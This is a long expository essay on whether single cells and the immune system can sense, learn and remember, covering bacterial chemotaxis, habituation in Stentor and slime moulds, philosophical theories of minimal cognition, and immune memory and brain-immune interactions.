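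To respond to an improvement, the cell needs a record of earlier conditions. According to *Networked Chemoreceptors Benefit Bacterial Chemotaxis Performance*, it compares a chemical's present level with its level over the previous few seconds, which is recorded through changes to the receptors. The enzyme CheR attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, and the enzyme CheB removes them. Receptors with more tags make CheA more active. So when an attractant suppresses CheA, tags build up until they cancel the effect, and their number then reflects the new concentration.

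In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) held hundreds of cells still, suddenly changed the amount of attractant flowing past them, and found that the cells took about ten seconds to adapt. The kinase's first response takes only about a twentieth of a second. The cell therefore reacts to a rise almost at once, but if the concentration stays high, it goes back to tumbling at its usual rate and can still respond to a further rise.

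### Why the adaptation is exact

After the concentration of attractant changes, the activity of CheA returns exactly to its old level. Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, call this precise adaptation and model how it can hold over several orders of magnitude of concentration. In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a mechanism that achieves this precision without requiring exactly the right amount of every enzyme, which a growing and dividing cell could hardly maintain. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed that this mechanism is an example of what engineers call integral feedback.

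A simplified version fits in two lines. Let *a* be the activity of CheA, *m* the amount by which the methyl tags raise it, and *L* the amount by which the attractant lowers it:

*a* = *m* − *L*

d*m*/d*t* = *R* − *B a*

The second line gives the rate at which *m* changes. CheR adds tags at a constant rate *R*, because it is always working at full capacity. CheB removes tags only from active receptors, so it works faster when *a* is higher. The tags stop changing only when *R* = *B a*, that is, when *a* equals *R*/*B*. The attractant does not appear in this condition, so the resting activity is the same however much attractant there is. If we call the resting activity *a*\*, the second line becomes d*m*/d*t* = *B*(*a*\* − *a*), and adding up the changes over time gives

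*m*(*t*) = *m*(0) + *B* ∫ (*a*\* − *a*) d*t*

The tags therefore hold a running total of past errors, which mathematicians call an integral.

Suppose *R* is 5 and *B* is 0.5, so the resting activity is 10. With no attractant, *m* is also 10. When attractant arrives, *L* jumps to 4 and activity drops to 6. In the next second CheR adds 5 units and CheB removes 3, which raises *m* to 12 and activity to 8. Activity then rises to 9 and 9.5, halving the remaining gap each second until it is back at 10, with *m* at 14. If *L* had jumped to 8 instead, activity would have fallen to 2 and then climbed through 6, 8 and 9 to the same 10.

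A simpler controller would make the correction proportional to the current error. If *m* were always 10 plus the present shortfall in activity, the first dose would leave activity stuck at 8, because only a lasting error of 2 would sustain the correction. An integral controller can maintain its correction after the error is gone.

If the cell makes twice as much CheR, the resting activity in the example doubles, but activity still returns exactly to the new level. Uri Alon and colleagues tested this in 1999 by changing the amounts of chemotaxis proteins in living cells. Resting behaviour and adaptation time varied a great deal, but the precision of adaptation did not.

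A car's cruise control can also use integral feedback, so exact adaptation does not distinguish cells from machines. Adaptation holds only a signal steady, which keeps the sensor working. This is not quite homeostasis, because the energy supply that the cell needs to live may rise or fall while CheA activity stays at its resting level.

### One bit every two minutes

Mattingly and colleagues also measured how much information the cell acquires as it swims. They used bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They tracked swimming cells to measure the signal, which is the changes in concentration a cell meets, and measured the kinase's response and random noise in cells held still. The signal depends on the cell's own movement, so even a cell that cannot respond to chemicals shows some correlation between the signal and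 how it swims. They therefore counted only the signal's influence on the cell.

The information rate was about 0.22 *g*² bits per second, where *g* is the steepness of the gradient per millimetre on a logarithmic scale. If the concentration rises by about a fifth over each millimetre, *g* is about 0.2, and the cell gets roughly 0.009 bits per second, or one bit every two minutes. A run lasts about a second, and the cell would need about one bit to determine before each tumble whether the concentration was rising, so on any single run it has less than a hundredth of the information it would need. The cell still climbs the gradient because a slight bias adds up over many runs.

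Mattingly and colleagues derived the maximum speed at which a cell can climb a chemical gradient, given the rate at which it gets information. This limit grows with the square root of the information rate, so a cell with a quarter of the information could climb at half the speed. In theory, a hundredth of a bit per second is enough for a cell to climb at about 6 per cent of its swimming speed. Real cells climbed at about 66 per cent of the limit, so they use their limited information efficiently.

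A later paper by much the same group, *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024), found that the cells have so little information because they lose most of it to noise in their own signalling. In shallow gradients they captured at most about 1.4 per cent of the information available from the arriving molecules. By contrast, the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell had argued in the 1970s that bacteria sense chemicals about as well as physics allows, given that molecules reach them at random. The cells are close to optimal at using information but far from optimal at collecting it, so calling them "efficient" without saying at what can mislead.

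### What a pond cell learns from sixty taps

Chemotaxis is a poor example of learning because the bacterium's record lasts for seconds and the rule for using it stays the same. A better example is *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped cell about a millimetre long that anchors itself in ponds and filters food from the water. When knocked, it contracts into a ball and cannot feed until it stretches out again. After repeated harmless knocks it stops contracting, a form of learning called habituation.

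An organism that stops responding may just be tired, so researchers look for other signs of habituation. *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* names recovery after rest as the sign that separates habituation from fatigue, but a tired muscle also recovers after rest. A stronger stimulus is a useful further check. *Stentor* that have stopped responding to a mild knock still contract fully when the knock is harder, which an exhausted cell could not do.

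The Harvard study *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* measured the effect. A device tapped dishes of cells 60 times, let them rest for one to five hours and tapped them 60 times again. The researchers varied the interval between taps from one to three minutes and analysed 100 cells under each of 12 combinations of interval and rest, which gave 144,000 responses. With taps a minute apart, the typical cell's chance of contracting halved after about 11 taps. After an hour's rest, the same drop took about a third fewer taps.

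The faster relearning suggests that some trace of the first series remains even after the cell has started responding again. A reviewer of the study, who had found the same effect in earlier work, had long suspected instead that the cells had not fully recovered. In that case, the second series would continue the first learning curve from partway down, and a cell contracting at six taps in ten would learn equally fast in either series. The Harvard group compared learning speeds at matching levels of response and found that they differed, which persuaded the reviewer.

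The cell behaves roughly like two leaky buckets. Each tap on the cell adds water to the first bucket, and the fuller that bucket is, the less likely the cell is to contract. The water drains away during the rest, but some of it runs into a second bucket, which drains more slowly and speeds up learning next time. The bacterium's methyl tags act like a bucket with no leak because they keep a running total. The same few parts can therefore produce both adaptation and a simple kind of learning.

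Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, looked for the chemistry behind habituation. They gave the cells drugs that block the production of new proteins, which usually impairs lasting memories in animals. The cells instead habituated faster and remembered for longer. The researchers concluded that *Stentor* needs new proteins to forget, and that it learns by altering proteins it already has, probably touch receptors on its surface. Extra calcium in the water improved learning. A drug that blocks CaMKII, an enzyme also involved in animal learning, made learning slower and weaker, but the drug also blocks certain calcium channels, so it is unclear which effect was responsible. The memory also survived cell division.

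Wallace Marshall, the senior scientist, suggested in UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) that neurons may have inherited this machinery from older cells that were already learning before brains existed. That is possible, but cells use calcium and phosphate tags for many jobs, and two lineages could have begun using them for learning independently. The memory's survival through division may also have a simple explanation. If the memory consists of altered receptors spread over the cell's surface, each daughter cell gets some of them.

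The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with many nuclei that can spread over a large area, habituates to chemicals. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes experiments in which it could reach food only by crossing a bridge containing quinine, which it normally avoids. Over five days it became less reluctant to cross. It also habituated to caffeine. Slime moulds used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and those used to caffeine still avoided quinine, which rules out tiredness and a general loss of sensitivity. When a habituated slime mould fused with a genetically identical one, the learned response survived the fusion.

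### Can a single cell associate two things?

Habituation involves only one stimulus. In *associative learning*, an organism learns that one thing predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a sound that came before food. For most of the last century, biologists believed that single cells could habituate but not learn associations.

The American psychologist Beatrice Gelber challenged this in the 1950s with *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism. She repeatedly lowered a platinum wire into a drop of water containing the cells, sometimes baiting it with bacteria. More and more cells clung to the wire, even when she finally lowered a clean one. Critics objected that the bait had left bacteria in the water and that the cells had gathered where the food was. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* recounts that a later team repeated Gelber's main result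 but found that stirring the water before the last test abolished it. The critics would expect this, but stirring might also have disturbed the cells enough to erase a memory.

Gershman, Balbi and colleagues argued in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021) that the criticisms of Gelber were open to reinterpretation. Gershman told The Scientist, in *Can Single Cells Learn*, that the criticism "stuck" because people already tended to think that such organisms could not learn. He may be right about the history, but bacteria in the water could still explain Gelber's results. A 2021 review by Loy and colleagues found that experiments on associative learning in single-celled organisms had clear limits and did not always replicate.

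Gershman's group has since reported associative learning in *Stentor*, in a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when Refractor covered it. The researchers gave the cells a weak tap, followed a second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Rambler, a Russian news site, reported that over ten rounds the cells first became more likely to contract at the weak tap, then less likely, and that weak taps alone did not produce the initial rise. The group interprets this to mean that the cells came to associate the weak tap with the strong one, and that habituation then reduced the response.

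This design avoids Gelber's problem with leftover food. But strong taps might make cells more sensitive in general, as a loud bang makes people startle at small noises for a while. Comparing them with cells given only weak taps cannot rule that out. A better comparison would give other cells the same number of weak and strong taps, timed so that neither predicts the other. If the rise appears only when the weak tap comes just before the strong one, the case for association is much stronger.

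Models make learning in cells more plausible. *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes minimal genetic circuits for habituation, and Chis-Ciure and Levin point to simulated gene networks that show even Pavlovian conditioning. In these simulations, repeatedly activating two inputs together strengthens the effect of one of them on an output. But if a handful of interacting genes can learn, learning is weaker evidence of a mind.

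### Self-maintenance as the root of cognition

The experiments presuppose that a cell has to keep making itself and that things can go well or badly for it. Some theorists think this is the important fact about these cells.

The philosopher Hans Jonas based his account on need. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he observed that an organism, unlike a stone, continues to exist only by constantly replacing its material. It does not depend on any particular matter, but it always needs more. It therefore has to work to stay in existence, and its surroundings matter to it. Jonas found the first trace of inwardness in metabolism itself. In his view, inwardness increases with the distance between a need and its satisfaction. A plant absorbs what touches its roots and leaves, but an animal may have to perceive distant prey and keep wanting it through a long chase. People can also picture things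 that are not there.

Jonas's account explains why a bacterium can have interests and a stone can't. His inference from need to inwardness is weaker. He thought we could recognise inwardness in other organisms because we are living bodies ourselves and know need from the inside. But a sceptic can accept that bacteria need sugar and still deny that they have any inner experience.

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela tried to define life without referring to inner experience. They called its organisation *autopoiesis*, or self-production, meaning a network of processes that makes the components and boundary that keep it going. A cell's chemistry makes its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals from drifting apart. A car factory makes cars but has to buy its walls and robots. Maturana and Varela also identified living with cognition. On their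 view, an organism's way of living determines which differences in its surroundings matter to it, as sugar matters to *E. coli* and a radio broadcast doesn't. A nervous system widens the range of things an organism can interact with, which extends its cognition but doesn't create it. Dodig-Crnkovic (2020), in *Morphological Computation and Learning to Learn In Natural Intelligent Systems And AI*, follows them in attributing some degree of cognition to everything alive. In bacteria, she says, it consists of metabolism plus movement, and she stresses that her degrees are different kinds of capacity, not points on a continuous scale.

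Dennett thought autopoiesis was a generalised version of the old theory that organisms consist of cells, and that it told cell biologists nothing new. The philosopher Evan Thompson, who had defended autopoiesis in his book *Mind in Life*, answered in *Reply to Commentaries* (2011) that the old theory explains where cells come from but not what organisation makes a cell an individual. He argued that Dennett's design stance misses this organisation too. Thompson agreed that it is often useful to describe a bacterium as, for example, a device that turns a rise in aspartate into fewer tumbles, but he objected that such descriptions leave out the fact that the organism produces and maintains the device. He admitted, however, that there were problems with treating autopoiesis as sufficient for life, let alone for mind.

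In 2005, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that autopoiesis alone cannot make one situation better or worse than another for a system that survives both, because a system either produces itself or it doesn't. For example, a cell might have 14 units of energy, lose one every minute, and die if its reserve falls below 10. If it carries on unchanged, it remains fully autopoietic for another four minutes and then dies. Di Paolo argued that the decline is bad from the cell's own point of view only if the cell can register that it is heading towards the limit and act in time to avoid it. He called this ability *adaptivity*.

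Adaptivity lets the self-maintenance theories grade systems, because some systems can cope with more kinds of threat than others or act on them sooner. It also explains why the running total in a methylated receptor might matter, since a cell that compares present and past conditions can respond to a trend. Di Paolo holds that an agent must regulate its exchanges with its surroundings as well as its interior. He later developed this idea with Xabier Barandiaran and Marieke Rohde into three conditions: an agent must be a distinct individual, be a source of activity and act by its own norms.

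*E. coli* meets Di Paolo's standard of adaptivity more clearly in some of its responses than in others. Its aspartate receptor responds to aspartate whether the cell is starving or well fed, which is more like a fixed habit. Another receptor, Aer, responds to changes in the cell's own energy production, so swimming that depends on it is closer to what Di Paolo had in mind.

The philosopher Pamela Lyon cares less about a single defining organisation. In 2006 she distinguished an *anthropogenic* approach to cognition, which starts from human abilities and looks for them elsewhere, from a *biogenic* one, which starts from what living things must do to stay alive. Her 2020 definition, which Chis-Ciure and Levin quote, covers the mechanisms by which an organism becomes familiar with features of its surroundings, values them and interacts with them "in order to meet existential needs". Those needs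 are survival, growth and reproduction, a list close to Aristotle's for the nutritive soul.

In 2021, Lyon and several colleagues set out a basic toolkit of such capacities as part of research on *basal cognition*, meaning sensing, memory, learning and decision-making in organisms or cells without a nervous system. Organisms can have more of these tools or more elaborate versions of them, so on Lyon's account cognition grows by addition. With Ken Cheng, she has since called for cognitive science to shift its main focus from brains to the cells that came before them. *E. coli* easily meets the definition of cognition. The definition describes what cognition does for organisms, but because it includes the tie to survival from the start, it can't be used as evidence that nothing else could have cognition.

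### Critics who ask for more than life

Alvaro Moreno, Jon Umerez and Jesús Ibañez, of the University of the Basque Country, argued in 1997 that cognition grows out of life but is not the same thing. In a bacterium, they thought, the molecules that carry signals belong to the same chemical network that builds and repairs the cell, so its responses are part of its upkeep. A nervous system, by contrast, can change its electrical patterns greatly while the body's chemistry stays much the same. This lets the patterns form a system with its own rules, *decoupled* from metabolism though still dependent on it for energy. On their account, only such a system is cognitive, which excludes *Stentor* however well it learns.

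Chemotaxis, however, is already partly decoupled from metabolism. The biochemist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use and ignores others that it can. Its receptors respond to a molecule's shape rather than to its value as food, and CheY only carries the message. Neurons may also be less separate from metabolism than the argument assumes, if Dennett was right in his later years that their competition for energy is part of how the brain works. Decoupling therefore looks like a matter of degree, and drawing a line at the first nervous system needs some further justification. Speed would be one, since a network of nerves can go through many states in the time a bacterium takes to adapt once.

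In a 2006 paper, Marc van Duijn, Fred Keijzer and Daan Franken set a lower threshold for cognition. They require *sensorimotor coordination*, in which an organism's movements change what it senses, which in turn changes how it moves. When lactose is available and glucose is not, *E. coli* starts making the enzymes that digest lactose. This response is flexible and useful, but they don't count it as cognition because the cell only adjusts its own chemistry. They do count swimming up a chemical gradient, because each run alters the concentration the cell meets next. The system must also be autopoietic, so a toy car that turns round when it hits a wall fails their test even though it moves and senses.

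Their criterion explains why swimming seems more mindlike than digestion, but it counts against organisms that stay in place. A plant that reshapes its leaves or a slime mould that slowly spreads across a dish also changes its relation to its surroundings. Many more organisms meet the criterion if growth counts as movement; otherwise, the theory needs a reason why speed should matter.

The American philosopher Fred Adams made a more basic objection in 2018, accusing researchers of stretching words such as "learning", "memory" and "decision" until they no longer meant what they mean in psychology. As Chis-Ciure and Levin summarise his position, real cognition involves representations that are about something, present it under a particular aspect, and can be false. Someone who believes that the morning star is bright but doubts that the evening star is, without realising that both are Venus,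 is thinking of the same planet under two aspects.

It is unclear whether *E. coli* meets the last condition. Mattingly and colleagues' 2021 experiments used an attractant, methyl-aspartate, that is closely related to aspartate but that the bacterium cannot live on. The state of the cells' receptors was wrong if it stands for "food", but accurate if it stands only for "more molecules of this shape". Nothing in the cell's chemistry seems to settle which description is correct.

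Fred Dretske, an American philosopher on whose work Adams draws, discussed the same difficulty in 1986 using bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, swimming towards magnetic north takes them down into mud and away from oxygen that would poison them. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. Their internal compass could then be said to misrepresent where the oxygen is, or to represent the magnetic field correctly. Dretske thought there might be no answer as to which in so simple a creature, but he suggested that learning could provide one. If an organism can keep learning new signs of the same danger, the signs will vary while the danger stays the same, so it makes more sense to say that its inner state is about the danger. If the result on associative learning in *Stentor* holds up, it would bring a single cell closer to meeting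 this condition, but linking one weak tap to one strong one is far from an open-ended ability to learn new signs.

Chis-Ciure and Levin give a different answer, using the flatworms that Levin's group induced to grow two heads. An electrical pattern in the uncut worm's tissue corresponds to the number of heads it will grow after an injury, which can differ from the number it has now. They argue that the pattern represents something that is not yet the case, and that tissue can misread such patterns and build the wrong anatomy. This is better evidence than the methyl-aspartate case, because the pattern can differ from the worm's present body. But it concerns large groups of cells rather than single cells, and it does little to meet the condition about aspects, since nobody has shown that a worm's tissue can represent two heads in one way and fail to recognise them in another.

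Carrie Figdor, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, objects on evolutionary grounds to the borrowing of terms. Biologists treat the wings of a bat and of a fly as different traits because they evolved separately, even though both are for flying. She thinks "memory" in a bacterium and in a mouse needs the same care, because a shared function does not make them the same trait. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that describing a system as cognitive is a claim about which tools work on it, and that different observers may rightly use different ones. They would settle such questions by seeing which descriptions lead to new discoveries, and they propose using search efficiency to quantify the comparison. Adams can accept all of those discoveries, because a metaphor can also lead researchers to good experiments.

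## What the immune system recognises, learns and remembers

Immunologists have spoken of "recognition", "learning" and "memory" for decades, and have met less opposition than biologists who apply these words to single cells. Immune memory, at least, is easy to observe. After a measles outbreak in 1781, the Faroe Islands had no measles for 65 years. In 1846 the disease returned, and about 6,000 of the 7,800 islanders fell ill. Peter Panum, a Danish doctor who went to help, found that none of the old people who had had measles in 1781 caught it again.

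They owed this protection to the *adaptive* immune system, which changes with experience. The *innate* immune system responds faster, within minutes or hours, to features that many microbes share, such as materials in bacterial cell walls. The division isn't absolute. Ciaunica, Shmeleva and Levin (2023) cite evidence in *The brain is not mental!* that innate defences also respond faster to something they have encountered before. But adaptive immunity is far more specific, so having had measles doesn't protect anyone from mumps.

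### How the body arrives at an antibody that fits

The adaptive system uses two kinds of white blood cell, B cells and T cells. Each cell carries many copies of one receptor, a protein that binds to molecules whose shape fits it. B cells can also release their receptors into the blood as antibodies, which stick to an invader and block it or mark it for destruction. The body has to be ready for shapes its ancestors never met. In the early twentieth century, Karl Landsteiner showed that animals make antibodies even against chemicals that do not occur in nature. People have only about 20,000 genes, so they can't inherit a separate gene for every receptor.

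Each developing B or T cell assembles its receptor genes at random from a small set of DNA segments. For the larger of the two protein chains in an antibody, a human B cell joins one of about 40 segments of one type, one of about 23 of another and one of 6 of a third, which allows 40 × 23 × 6 = 5,520 combinations. The smaller chain allows about 320, so there are about 1.8 million possible pairs. The cell also adds and removes a few letters of DNA at random wherever it joins two segments, which raises the number of possible antibodies to an estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁸. A person has roughly a trillion (10¹²) B and T cells, so each body holds only a sample of the possible receptors, and even identical twins hold different samples.

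Because receptors are generated at random, some inevitably fit the body's own molecules. T cells mature in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, where other cells show them fragments of the body's proteins on special display molecules. A T cell that binds such a fragment strongly usually dies, and so does one that cannot bind the display molecules at all. At most about one in twenty survives. A gene called AIRE makes thymus cells produce small amounts of proteins that normally occur only in other organs, such as insulin. In people born without a working copy of this gene, the immune system attacks several of their own organs. B cells go through a similar test in the bone marrow, where some can rebuild a receptor that binds the body's own molecules too strongly.

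When a virus enters the body, perhaps one B cell in 100,000 has a receptor that fits part of it. If that cell also gets a signal from a helper T cell that responds to the same virus, it starts to divide. At two divisions a day, one cell has about a thousand descendants after five days (2¹⁰ = 1,024), all with the same receptor. The first antibodies take about a week to appear, long enough for a person to get quite ill. The Australian immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet named this process *clonal selection* in 1957. In his theory, the fitting receptor exists before the virus arrives, and the virus only determines which cells multiply. The chemist Linus Pauling had championed an earlier theory, in which an antibody folds round the invader and takes its shape, like clay pressed onto a coin.

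The fit then improves in small clusters within the lymph nodes, called germinal centres, where dividing B cells switch on an enzyme that alters their receptor genes. It changes about one letter in a thousand at each division, roughly a million times the usual rate of mutation. The relevant stretches of DNA are about 700 letters long, so each division makes slightly less than one change on average. Most changes do nothing or make the fit worse. But the cells compete for pieces of the invader, and those that capture more get more help from T cells and divide again. After a few weeks, the antibodies typically bind ten to a hundred times more tightly than at first.

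Jefferson Foote and Herman Eisen argued in 1995 that this improvement has a limit. Within several minutes, a B cell takes in what it has bound, so a receptor that could hold on for days captures hardly more than one that holds on for an hour, and the test cannot tell them apart.

After the infection, most of the new cells die. Some remain as memory cells, and others settle in the bone marrow and release antibodies for years. If the same virus comes back, the body starts with many more cells that fit it, with receptors that have already improved, and responds within a few days. This memory can last a lifetime. In 2008, researchers found that people who had lived through the 1918 influenza pandemic still had B cells that made antibodies against that virus.

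### Autoimmunity and allergy

The tests in the thymus and the bone marrow let some dangerous cells through. In type 1 diabetes, T cells destroy the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas. In rheumatic fever, antibodies against a throat bacterium also bind to heart tissue because parts of the bacterium and the tissue have similar shapes.

An allergy is a different kind of mistake. The antibodies of someone with a peanut allergy fit a peanut protein very well, but the protein is harmless. After an early exposure, IgE antibodies attach to mast cells, which are full of histamine and other chemicals. At the next exposure, these cells release their contents within minutes, and the reaction can be fatal.

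Distinguishing one molecule from another is a separate task from detecting whether a molecule is dangerous. The immune system detects danger indirectly, from signs such as tissue damage or bacterial material nearby. Many vaccines therefore contain an irritant as well as a piece of the microbe, because the piece alone often provokes little response.

### Learning in the oldest layer

Dennett placed immune defence in the nutritive soul, the layer he thought was not much like a mind. Yet adaptive immunity generates and tests candidates, as the creatures in his Tower do, and it doesn't fit neatly on any one floor. The cells undergo Darwinian selection, since they vary at random and only some survive to multiply. But the animal changes its responses within its own lifetime, which a Darwinian creature cannot do. The thymus even does something Dennett reserved for Popperian creatures. It uses stored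 information about the body to eliminate bad candidates before they can act, so T cells die instead of the animal. However, the thymus screens only for attacks on the body, whereas a Popperian bird can screen its plans for many kinds of trouble.

An immune system is low on Dennett's ranking of control systems but partway up his ranking of methods for finding out what to do. This counts against the view that learning appears only once an animal has nerves.

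Adaptive immunity shows that learning does not depend on nerves, but not that learning is older than nerves or that nerves inherited it from the immune system. Receptors assembled in this way occur only in jawed vertebrates, which appeared between 400 and 500 million years ago, long after the first nervous systems. Single cells are better evidence that learning is older than nerves. *Stentor* habituates without a nervous system, and many bacteria have an immune memory called CRISPR. These bacteria can cut out a piece of an attacking virus's DNA and store it in their own genome. They and their descendants then use copies of the piece to find and cut up the same virus.

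### Traffic between the brain and the immune system

In the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Ader was studying how rats learn to avoid a taste. As Gough (2024) recounts in *Between Mind and Body?*, he gave them saccharin together with a drug that made them sick. When he later made them take saccharin alone, some died of infections, and the more saccharin they took, the more of them died. The drug also suppressed the immune system, and Ader suspected that the taste had come to do the same. He and the immunologist Nicholas Cohen later confirmed this, although many immunologists were sceptical.

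The brain probably did the learning in this case. Damage to the insula, a region of the cortex that monitors the body's state, impairs such conditioning. In *Retrieval of conditioned immune response in male mice*, Kayyal, Cruciani and colleagues traced recall of the conditioned response to two-way connections between the front of the insula, which represents tastes, and the back, which represents immune responses.

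Koren, Krot and colleagues (2020), in *Remembering immunity*, tested whether the insula holds information about particular inflammations. They gave mice a chemical that inflames the colon. Two days later they injected a drug that permanently marked whichever insular neurons were active over roughly the next day. The marked neurons then produced an artificial receptor that allowed a second drug to activate them. After four weeks, when the mice had recovered, the researchers gave them the second drug daily for four days. About 49 per cent of the marked neurons became active, compared with 6 per cent in control mice whose neurons lacked the receptor. White blood cells gathered in the lining of the colon, and two signalling molecules that promote inflammation increased. The blood and the nearby lymph nodes showed no significant change.

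To test whether stimulating any part of the insula would inflame the gut, the researchers marked neurons before, during or after the inflammation in three groups of about six to eight mice each. Only reactivating the neurons marked during the inflammation brought it back. More neurons had been active at that time, so their number could have explained the result. The researchers therefore stimulated about twice as many insular neurons, regardless of when they had been active, and the colon did not respond. When they repeated the experiment with peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, reactivating the neurons marked during it set off immune activity in the abdomen but not in the colon.

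These controls are good evidence that the neurons carry information about a particular inflammation, but it is less clear what that information is. Koren and colleagues acknowledged that the neurons might encode damage to the tissue, and that reactivating them might replay the signals of injury and prompt a fresh response from the body. The revived inflammation also differed from the original in some details. Their peer-reviewed version, *Insular cortex neurons encode and retrieve specific immune responses*, followed in 2021. According to the review *Role of stress and early-life stress*, they also found that inhibiting the insula during colitis eased the inflammation.

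*Immunoception*, another review from the same group, calls such traces "immunengrams", after the engram, a term for the physical trace of a memory. They are quite different from the memory in B and T cells. The neurons can start inflammation in roughly the right place, but there is no evidence that they store the design of an antibody. The experiments didn't test for that, because the researchers inflamed the tissue with irritants, not an infection that B cells would have to learn to fight.

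Other circuits regulate inflammation as it happens. Jin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A body–brain circuit that regulates body inflammatory responses*, injected mice with material from bacterial walls and found brainstem neurons that this activated. When they silenced these neurons, a molecule that promotes inflammation rose to about 800 picograms per millilitre of blood instead of 200, while one that restrains it reached only about 250 instead of 750. Stimulating the neurons had the opposite effect, but only in mice that had received the bacterial material, so this circuit adjusts inflammation rather than starting it. Information about the two kinds of molecule reaches the brain through separate fibres of the vagus nerve. This is ordinary homeostatic feedback, with the brain as part of the loop.

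Hashimoto, Hepler and colleagues (2026), in *Central neurons encode interleukin-1β signals and mediate stress-induced inflammation*, found neurons that can start an inflammatory response. In a brain region involved in stress, they marked cells that responded to the inflammatory molecule interleukin-1β. Reactivating these cells raised another inflammatory molecule, interleukin-6, from about 26 to 276 picograms per millilitre. Restraining a mouse, which causes stress without infection, activated the same cells and had similar effects. But when the researchers destroyed the cells, interleukin-1β raised interleukin-6 as much as before, and only its effect on heart rate was smaller. The brain can evidently drive the rise in interleukin-6, but the body can also produce it by other routes.

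The brain can influence adaptive immunity too. *Neuro-immune interactions in tumors, immune-related disorders, and infections* describes a pathway from certain neurons to the spleen that strengthens the antibody response to vaccines.

### How far to take the comparison with a mind

The Israeli immunologist Irun Cohen argued in 1992 that immunology needed a "cognitive paradigm", because clonal selection explains which cells multiply but not how the body chooses a suitable response. He proposed that the immune system has a built-in picture of some of the body's own molecules, an "immunological homunculus", which helps it interpret what it meets. Ciaunica and colleagues report that Cohen and Sol Efroni later compared immune decisions to the wisdom of crowds. A single immune cell detects only what its own receptors bind, but many cells exchanging signals can produce a joint response. The comparison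 fairly describes B cells that wait for help from T cells. It is weaker evidence of a mind, because markets also combine scattered information and few people would say that they think.

Varela, who had helped to define autopoiesis, drew on a theory by the Danish immunologist Niels Jerne. In 1974 Jerne proposed that antibodies bind to one another as well as to invaders, which would make the immune system a web of reactions to itself that a virus merely disturbs. Varela argued in 1979 that the immune system was cognitive because it was sensitive to certain things, adapted flexibly and had this closed organisation. Antibodies against other antibodies do exist, but immunologists found little evidence that they control ordinary immune responses, and most had lost interest in the theory by about 1990. Clonal selection works without it, so the part of Varela's case that rests on Jerne's network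 is now weak.

Gough tries to avoid theoretical definitions of cognition. He takes the cognitive to be whatever the best possible cognitive science would study, and the psychological to be whatever the best possible psychology would study. He then gives reasons for both sciences to include the immune system. The immune system is closely connected to the brain, inflammation can cause low mood and social withdrawal, and a review of clinical trials found that talking therapies improved immune function. Gough also argues that psychologists would gain from studying some immune capacities in their own right, in reply to the objection that immunity merely influences the mind, as culture does.

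He nevertheless declines to call immunity mental. He would rather stop describing psychology as the study of the mind, partly because sellers of dubious remedies exploit the label "mind-body medicine". His argument is sensible advice about research, but it doesn't establish how mindlike an immune system is. He allows that "it's interesting and we can" may be reason enough for a science to study something, and by that standard psychology could study a system that has little in common with a mind.

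Ciaunica and colleagues go further, defining cognition minimally as information processing within a self-organising system. Every living cell is such a system, so they count every cell as cognitive and conclude that we should stop separating cognitive processes in the brain from bodily processes elsewhere. They write that "we literally think with all the cells of our bodies". They are right that the brain is a bodily organ made of cells, and the experiments in mice support their claim that neurons and immune cells regulate each other. But their conclusion that all cells are cognitive follows from their definition alone. Even if all cells are cognitive in this sense, we can still distinguish processes in the brain from those elsewhere, just as physiologists distinguish muscles from glands although all organs use energy.

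Some of the paper's evidence also depends on generous wording. Immune cells have receptors for stress hormones, which the paper describes as enabling the immune network to "pay attention to" stress, but in that sense the phrase would also describe a smoke detector's response to smoke. The paper explicitly does not try to explain how mental states arise, so it leaves open whether anything in a lymph node resembles a thought or feeling.

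### Are "recognition" and "memory" only metaphors?

The objection that these words are metaphors is strongest for "recognition". A receptor binds a molecule because their shapes and electric charges match, much as a key fits a lock, and a lock recognises a key only metaphorically. Gough answers that the cognitive models researchers apply to immunity are hard to interpret without something like representations. He argues that if we can reinterpret these models without representations for immunity, we can do the same for the brain. That is a fair point about the models, but there is other evidence about brains. People can think about measles when none is present, and nobody has shown anything similar in an immune system.

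The word "memory" is better justified. A lasting, specific change in Panum's islanders improved their response to the same disease 65 years later. Psychologists look for much the same thing when they test an animal's memory, because they can't ask the animal what it remembers.

"Learning" is harder to judge, because no single B cell learns to bind a virus. The population changes as some cells multiply and others die. If this process only selected cells that already bound the virus well, it would be like a school that admits only children who already speak French and so teaches no one French. But in the germinal centres, repeated mutation and selection produce receptors that fit better than any the body had at the start. Jerne suggested in 1967 that the brain might also learn by selecting among patterns it already has, which would make selection one way of learning.

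The immune system can also associate two things, in a limited way. Babies respond poorly to the sugar coat of *Haemophilus influenzae* type b, a bacterium that causes meningitis. Vaccine makers therefore attach the sugar to a protein, such as a harmless form of tetanus toxin. A B cell that binds the sugar takes in the protein with it and displays fragments of the protein on its surface. A helper T cell that responds to the protein then signals the B cell to multiply, and the baby makes antibodies against the sugar. This resembles Pavlov's procedure because the sugar gains its effect from something that came with it. But the two molecules have to be physically joined, whereas a dog can link a sound to food that arrives a moment later.

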